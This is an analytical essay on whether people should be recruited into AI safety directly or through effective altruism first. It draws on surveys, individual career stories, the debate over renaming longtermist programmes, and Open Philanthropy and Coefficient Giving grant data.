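The team ran a similar survey in 2023 and published some of the results in March 2026. Its 329 respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at organisations working on AI policy and safety, and promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to name their four most important influences without a list to choose from, and 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. Respondents named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%), EA Global and its regional conferences (12%), and Yudkowsky's writing, much of which is about AI and clear thinking (11%).

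Only 2% named MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and 2% named the online AI Safety Fundamentals course. Both programmes were only a few years old, so few of their graduates could have been established in the field by 2023. The published figures also don't separate university EA groups from AI safety groups.

The funder wanted to evaluate its own grants and again chose whom to ask, so the 60% may partly reflect whom it already knew. Even a perfect sample would count only the people who arrived by each route, not everyone who tried it. Suppose that 1,000 students join EA groups and 50 of them end up working on AI safety, while 100 students take an AI safety course and 10 of them do. Five-sixths of the new workers came through EA, but the students who took the course were twice as likely to end up working on AI safety. Neither survey shows how often each route succeeds, or what a route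 that hardly anyone had tried would have achieved.

Ryan Kidd is one example of someone who came to AI safety through EA. He read about AI at school but did not expect it to arrive soon. He returned to the idea through EA around 2020 and helped run the EA group at the University of Queensland during his physics PhD. His interest moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter, and then to AI after he read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. He took an AI safety course, joined the pilot of MATS and has helped lead the programme since late 2022.

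Adam Kaufman had long thought that superintelligence would be frightening, but he didn't expect anyone to build it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined a reading group run by the university's AI safety group, where he made most of his close friends. He became more worried as language models improved. He met Buck Shlegeris at one of the group's retreats, applied to MATS and took time off from his degree. He now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

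Kaufman's story is a counterexample to Laing's prediction. He got friends, mentors and a path into a job from a group that was about AI from the start, and he changed his plans for it. But the funder published both stories as successes. Many other students may have briefly attended the reading group and then chosen unrelated careers, and the same may be true of EA groups.

### Whether recruits can change their minds

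Kidd moved from one problem to another as he learned more, and Jelle Donders feared that people recruited for a single problem would not. Donders argued that someone who wants to do the most good will take existential risk seriously as long as it is a top priority, but someone who joined only to reduce existential risk has no comparable reason to leave if that changes. He worried that a movement of such people would become dogmatic, with a poorer grasp of the arguments and little contact with other causes. Barnes similarly worried that if the work made sense only on longtermist grounds and longtermism turned out to be false, recruits who had never been impartial between causes wouldn't switch to helping people alive now, as impartial altruists should.

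MacAskill had made a similar point in 2022 when he advised promoting goals rather than means. People who eat less meat for their health may replace beef with chicken, which doesn't help animals. He expected that if AI progress slowed and the near-term danger shrank, people who had joined because of that danger would move on to whatever they liked, whereas a longtermist would look for the next-best way to help the future.

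The commenter OllieBase suggested that EA might have taken much longer to identify existential risk as a priority if, in the early 2010s, it had stopped explaining its principles and just told people that some charities are extremely effective and that they should donate. He offered this mild pushback partly because people who hope for grants have an incentive not to disagree with a funder in public. He conceded that priorities had not changed much recently.

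His example would be a serious problem for a plan to replace EA outreach, but Zabel wanted to keep that outreach strong and move only some of the effort elsewhere. A field can change direction without every member being willing to change causes. That willingness matters mainly in people who hand out money, found organisations or advise others on their careers. A security engineer can protect an AI company's models without comparing her job with malaria prevention. Vanessa Kosoy went further and said she would take on talented people who did not care about AI risk, if they found the mathematics interesting.

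People recruited by a direct appeal might leave AI safety for better-paid jobs making AI more powerful. But MATS, which recruits directly for AI safety, reports that about eight of its alumni work in safety for every one who works on making AI more powerful. Many of those alumni may have come to MATS through EA, though, so the ratio doesn't show how often people recruited without EA stay in safety.

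Two surveys from 2023 show how people close to the question wanted to divide the work. The Meta Coordination Forum was a meeting of people who help run EA's shared institutions, and Zabel was among the invitees. Before it took place, 41 of the 45 people the organisers surveyed rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| AI safety work should include many more people who are not into EA | 5.7 |
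| Most EA outreach should include discussion of AI safety | 5.6 |
| Most AI safety outreach should be done without presenting EA ideas | 5.4 |
| The top 20 universities should have separate EA and AI safety groups | 5.4 |
| Some EA principles should be a core part of the AI safety field | 4.6 |

The 19 experts who answered Justen and colleagues also favoured some separation. Most agreed that EA-branded organisations wanting to contribute to AI safety should generally drop the brand. But most also thought that engaging with EA improves people's AI safety work by encouraging careful reasoning and sensible priorities. Some mentioned drawbacks, such as an association with cults and a tendency to steer promising researchers towards abstract or unproductive work. Justen and colleagues worked at CEA and warned that it was less likely to know experts who think EA makes people's work worse.

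These answers suggest that recruiters could reverse the usual order by bringing people in through the problem and introducing EA's way of comparing causes later, at least to those who will have to choose between projects. This would address much of Donders's objection. He wrote that nobody needs to "buy into EA" to contribute to a cause, and he too wanted more experiments.

### Honesty and public relations

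Zabel questioned the honesty of the EA-first route. The commenter JBentham replied that the direct route can be dishonest too, if recruiters persuade people with reasons other than the ones the recruiters themselves find most compelling. JBentham proposed that recruiters be open about their own views and say that they are trying to appeal to people with different ones.

That seems right, and it is easy to do. A doctor who is mainly worried about a patient's heart may tell him that exercise will help him sleep. She has done nothing wrong if that is true, but she would be deceiving him if he asked about his heart and she changed the subject. Kosoy has nothing to disclose, because her real reason is fear for herself and the people around her. A longtermist recruiter has a further motive to disclose, particularly when a recruit is about to choose between projects that would rank differently under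 the two motives.

Barnes suspected a less respectable reason for the whole shift. In November 2023 he listed several organisations, including Open Philanthropy, that had recently replaced "longtermism" with talk of catastrophic risks, and guessed that the change was almost entirely due to concern about public relations. The community had promoted longtermism loudly around the launch of MacAskill's 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, and he found it disorienting that it was now dropping the word with hardly any explanation. Changing the label while keeping the motive felt "somewhat deceptive" to him.

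Zabel answered that her preference for the new label was mostly not about public relations. She pointed to her 2022 draft and said that many people doing outreach at that time already cared mainly about AI or catastrophic risks but, out of habit, used words that described their interests poorly. Shorter AI timelines had since strengthened her preference.

The date of the draft supports her. She wrote it in July 2022, before MacAskill's book came out and four months before the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of EA's biggest donors. The scandal can't have prompted her argument, although it may have influenced her decision to publish in 2023 or made her readers more receptive.

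She could speak only for herself, but others in the discussion also rejected Barnes's explanation. Michael Townsend said that Giving What We Can's change "really was not based on PR" and that Zabel's post was among the arguments that had persuaded it. Kosoy objected that Barnes was treating everyone who does the work as a longtermist. She expected the field to attract more people who, like her, are not, so she thought the new label described a real coalition. The tests in which the public preferred "global catastrophic risk reduction" to "longtermism" came later, so any organisation that changed its name to improve its image was guessing.

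## How the post relates to Open Philanthropy's capacity building strategy

Zabel was well placed to run the experiments she asked for, because her team paid for much of this recruitment. She took over the work in early 2019 from Nick Beckstead, who had done it part-time. She described the team's work and the direction she wanted it to take in an Open Philanthropy update in March 2022, four months before she wrote the memo that became her post.

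By then Zabel had three colleagues on her team. Other Open Philanthropy teams funded research and policy work on longtermist problems, while hers funded efforts to find people to do that work. Her team committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020, $60 million in 2021, and more than $65 million in the first months of 2022.

### How the grants worked

Some of the money went to organisations whose staff recruit and advise people, such as 80,000 Hours, and some went directly to individuals, for instance as scholarships. Zabel expected the scholarships to achieve less per dollar, but they took very little of anyone's time. In 2022 she thought committed longtermists' time was scarcer than money, so she had begun to judge such programmes by what they achieved per hour of that time.

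Asya Bergal (2026), who joined the team in 2021, gives the basic argument for this kind of spending. Someone who takes a little time to persuade an equally talented friend to spend a career on a problem nearly doubles the effect of their own career. This works only if people's career choices are fairly easy to influence and the friend wouldn't have taken up the work anyway.

By 2022 Zabel's team was spending less time evaluating grants and more time creating things to fund. She already knew the main grantees, so evaluating them again taught her much less than the first evaluations had. The team's research, including its 2020 career survey, suggested that its grantees were finding promising people at a reasonable rate. More money had also become available. She expected most of what the team wanted to fund to be good enough, so longer investigations would rarely change a decision. The team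 invited proposals for outreach projects and new university courses, and offered undergraduate scholarships and early-career funding.

Zabel saw a risk that, in growing this way, the team might favor projects with impressive numbers over careful work with a few exceptional people, though the careful work seemed slightly more promising to her on reflection. She also warned against judging the team by how much it spent, because she thought that even among grants worth making, the best tenth achieved at least ten times as much per dollar as the worst tenth.

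Her plans for 2022 and after already included the direct route. She could imagine spending tens of millions of dollars more on several kinds of project, and the first on her list was outreach to bring people specifically into AI safety research, through student groups and the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. But she also wanted more books and videos about EA and longtermism, and more EA groups outside the English-speaking West. The two routes overlapped in practice, because an EA group in Cambridge was running the AI safety course.

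Zabel also noticed that good work on a problem recruits people by itself, because it gives newcomers something to join and shows that progress is possible. She thought many EA community builders underestimated how much they needed to understand a cause to persuade anyone to work on it.

### A new name and a new leader

When Zabel published her post in June 2023, she still called her team "Longtermist EA Community Growth". By 29 September, Open Philanthropy (2023) was advertising jobs on the same team under the name "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Open Philanthropy had also renamed the team's division from "Longtermism" to "Global Catastrophic Risks".

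Barnes asked for the reason in October, in a public question session titled *AMA* (Cotra, Hazell and colleagues, 2023). Ajeya Cotra, who by then led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking, replied that people did not need a longtermist philosophy to work on AI or biological risks. She said that Open Philanthropy had picked the name after a survey, and that it implied no particular change of strategy. Her colleague Luke Muehlhauser added that "global catastrophic risks" was the division's original name, and pointed to posts from 2015 and 2018 that used it. Barnes had therefore received an official explanation a month before he publicly guessed that the motive was public relations.

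Cotra's reason is close to the claim in Zabel's title, although Cotra did not mention the post. Her reason explains only why the team dropped "longtermism" from its name. The team also dropped "effective altruism", and nobody asked her about that.

In job descriptions from the same autumn, Open Philanthropy described the team's purpose in terms a longtermist might use: drawing attention and resources to problems that could end or drastically worsen "the future of sentient life". But the descriptions also singled out AI safety as a young field that needed help, because transformative AI might be only years or decades away. One new job was to handle a "large and increasing number" of applications for AI safety training and career support, and another was to look after university groups. Open Philanthropy had seen strong early results from groups whose members spent much of their time studying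 technical AI alignment, and it wanted to try the model at more universities, which is very close to the kind of experiment Zabel had proposed.

In early 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that Zabel was stepping down after more than five years. She had been looking for a chance to try something else for about a year. Eli Rose took over on an interim basis. Zabel is now managing director of Short Timelines Special Projects at Coefficient Giving, a team that looks for new initiatives that would be especially useful if transformative AI arrives soon, a possibility her argument about cruxes depended on.

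### Two calls for proposals

In August 2024 the team replaced its 2021 call for outreach projects with two new ones. Rose and Bergal's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invited projects that would bring new people into the field, support those already in it, or improve public discussion of the technology's good and bad effects. It particularly mentioned people from outside computer science. Rose and Bergal hoped to see projects such as a retreat for law students, a conference for economists, and a course to help software engineers move into information security for advanced AI, none of which would require participants to hear about EA first.

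In the companion call, Rose and Bergal offered to fund programmes and events on a range of subjects, listing effective altruism first, then catastrophic risks and biosecurity. Their examples of past grants included EA Global and a summer programme for Brazilian students interested in existential risk. They asked applicants with AI projects to use the other call, but said the choice was unlikely to affect the outcome. The split between the calls shows how the team described its interests in 2024, but is weak evidence of how it divided its money.

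The description of the capacity building team's work changed again in November 2025, when Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving and turned its programmes into funds. The team's AI work is now part of the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, and its work across several risks, including support for the EA community, is part of the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. Coefficient Giving said that the team's members, structure and work had not changed, and that the team had always done both kinds of work.

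### The team in 2026

Bergal describes the team as "mostly focused on AI". Its 11 staff make up a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers, and it gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its largest grantees include organisations on both routes. MATS, BlueDot Impact and Constellation recruit directly. MATS trains more than 100 aspiring AI safety researchers a year (Berger, 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*), BlueDot Impact runs online courses about AI, and Constellation is a research centre in Berkeley that hosts AI safety fellowships. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and 80,000 Hours are also among the largest grantees.

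Bergal thinks people still underrate this work. She believes many of the people AI safety organisations are now hiring for research and policy jobs could achieve more by starting or joining a project that recruits others. She is particularly keen on university groups and on workshops for young people, and recommends Kairos, which supports AI safety groups at universities. She accepts that recruitment can do harm by misrepresenting ideas, putting off possible allies or giving influence to the wrong people, but thinks the benefits have been much larger.

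The current job advertisement, Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (2026), moves further from the old name. Its description of the team mentions research on transformative AI and the wider community concerned with catastrophic risks, but not effective altruism. Coefficient Giving asks for experience in fields such as AI safety or biosecurity.

### Whether the money moved

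Readers would need to know how much the team spent on each route before and after June 2023 to check whether the reallocation Zabel proposed happened. The published totals are not broken down by route, and the grants database is a poor substitute for that breakdown.

Open Philanthropy relabelled old grants, so sorting them by programme would show no change in 2023. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Aaron Mayer — Effective Altruism Community Growth Projects* records an $85,000 grant for growing the EA community in July 2022. The grant is filed under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", although the team still had its old name at the time. Sorting the grants by hand would take many judgement calls, because some university groups teach both EA and AI safety.

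Other grants fit neither route. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support* lists about $4 million in December 2023 and $15.2 million in October 2024 for an organisation that advises donors. Those sums are large relative to the team's published total, which Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* gave as more than $350 million across 1,080 grants in spring 2024. By May 2025, Open Philanthropy had raised the figures to $440 million and 1,270 grants. The second Longview grant equals about a sixth of that increase of roughly $90 million.

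The totals are also hard to compare. Open Philanthropy reported that the team directed over $100 million in 2022, "more than double" the year before. Zabel had put the 2021 total at $60 million, so either the 2022 total was above $120 million or the two figures cover different things. Berger warned in 2025 that the database was becoming a less accurate picture of Open Philanthropy's work, because it generally leaves out money from donors other than its main funder, Good Ventures.

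Individual grants show that the direct route predates the post. Open Philanthropy's *Global Challenges Project General Support* describes a 2024 grant of $441,000 for student workshops on the risks of AI and biotechnology, which followed one in March 2023. By the end of 2023, the team had also funded AI alignment groups at Harvard and MIT.

The direct route has probably gained a larger share of the money since then, given how the team now describes itself and which organisations it funds most. This could have happened without a cut to the EA-first route. Suppose the EA-first route received $60 million of a $100 million budget in 2022 and $60 million of a $150 million budget in 2025. Its share would have fallen from 60% to 40% even though its funding stayed the same. Zabel might have welcomed that outcome, since she wanted to keep EA recruitment strong, but it would not be the transfer between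 routes that she described.

### What the post could have changed

Even clear evidence of a shift after June 2023 would not show that the post caused it. Zabel led the team when she wrote the memo and for some months after she published it, so the same judgement shaped both her essay and her grants. In March 2022 she was already planning more outreach on AI safety, so the post partly described a change that was under way.

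Events also gave Open Philanthropy reasons to move in the same direction. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, explains that Open Philanthropy had expected the FTX Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars to work on catastrophic risks. When FTX collapsed in late 2022, Open Philanthropy cut its estimate of future funding for this work by more than half. It assumes that each 1% drop in a field's funding makes the next dollar about 1% more useful, so it now estimated that additional money for catastrophic risks was more than twice as valuable. Berger had also come to think that AI would matter more than he had expected, because it was progressing rapidly, and new political interest made the risks easier to work on. Open Philanthropy began the review in which it considered these changes at the end of 2022, months before Zabel published her post.

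These developments explain why more money would go to AI and catastrophic risks, but they do not by themselves explain why recruiters should stop introducing people to EA first. Still, AI progress would probably have brought some of that change too, because a funder that takes applications depends on what people propose, and by autumn 2023 more and more applicants were proposing AI safety projects. Funding has continued to grow. Rosenfeld and maura (2025), in *Open Phil's GCR team is growing*, expected the whole division to give well over $500 million in 2025, more than 60% above 2024, and Coefficient Giving expects about $1 billion in 2026.

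The clearest evidence of the post's influence is that another organisation, Giving What We Can, renamed one of its cause areas from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks", partly because of Zabel's arguments. Michael Townsend, who confirmed her influence in the discussion that Barnes started, found longtermism very compelling and was disappointed to see people move away from it. By May 2025 he was working on Open Philanthropy's capacity building team. The new name was for donors, though, so the change isn't evidence of whether a direct appeal changes careers.

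### Two organisations that chose differently

CEA kept to the EA-first route. Zach Robinson, who became its chief executive in 2024 after working at Open Philanthropy, committed it to a "principles-first" policy of promoting EA's way of thinking above any single cause. He argued that people who share principles but work on different problems learn from each other. For example, AI safety advocates had asked animal welfare campaigners how to get companies to adopt voluntary standards. He also cited a 2019 survey in which 42% of respondents had changed their top cause since joining EA, which supports Donders's point that EA recruits can change direction.

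Robinson's career is a counterexample to Zabel's recommendation. A friend spent years trying to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA, and failed. Robinson thought AI safety was a delusion of privileged technologists. He took it seriously only after he joined Open Philanthropy for other reasons and spent many hours with people who worried about AI but also gave a tenth of their income to the global poor. He granted that others might have the opposite experience, and did not claim that either approach was much better. He wanted the field to have both approaches, which is close to what Zabel wanted.

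CEA's policy is not entirely independent of its funder. At its 2023 EA Global conferences, 64% of the cause-specific talks on the main stages were about existential risk. In 2024 it held an EA Global in the San Francisco Bay Area on catastrophic risks alone, and Robinson listed the funder's priorities among the reasons. The 2025 conference there had no such theme. A commenter objected that nobody can promote principles impartially if funders judge community builders by the causes their recruits choose. That criticism applies to Open Philanthropy, which has used its career surveys to learn which groups produce people who work on catastrophic risks. CEA has nevertheless kept its policy and planned for growth in 2026.

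80,000 Hours, by contrast, had introduced many people to EA through general career advice, but in 2025 the charity decided to concentrate on helping the world prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It made the change because it thought AGI might be only a few years away. Zabel had expected recruiters to respond this way when timelines shortened, but no evidence links the decision to her post. The change also makes it harder to tell from a count of grants by recipient which route the money supported, because grants to 80,000 Hours mostly supported the EA-first route in 2021 and mostly support the direct route today.
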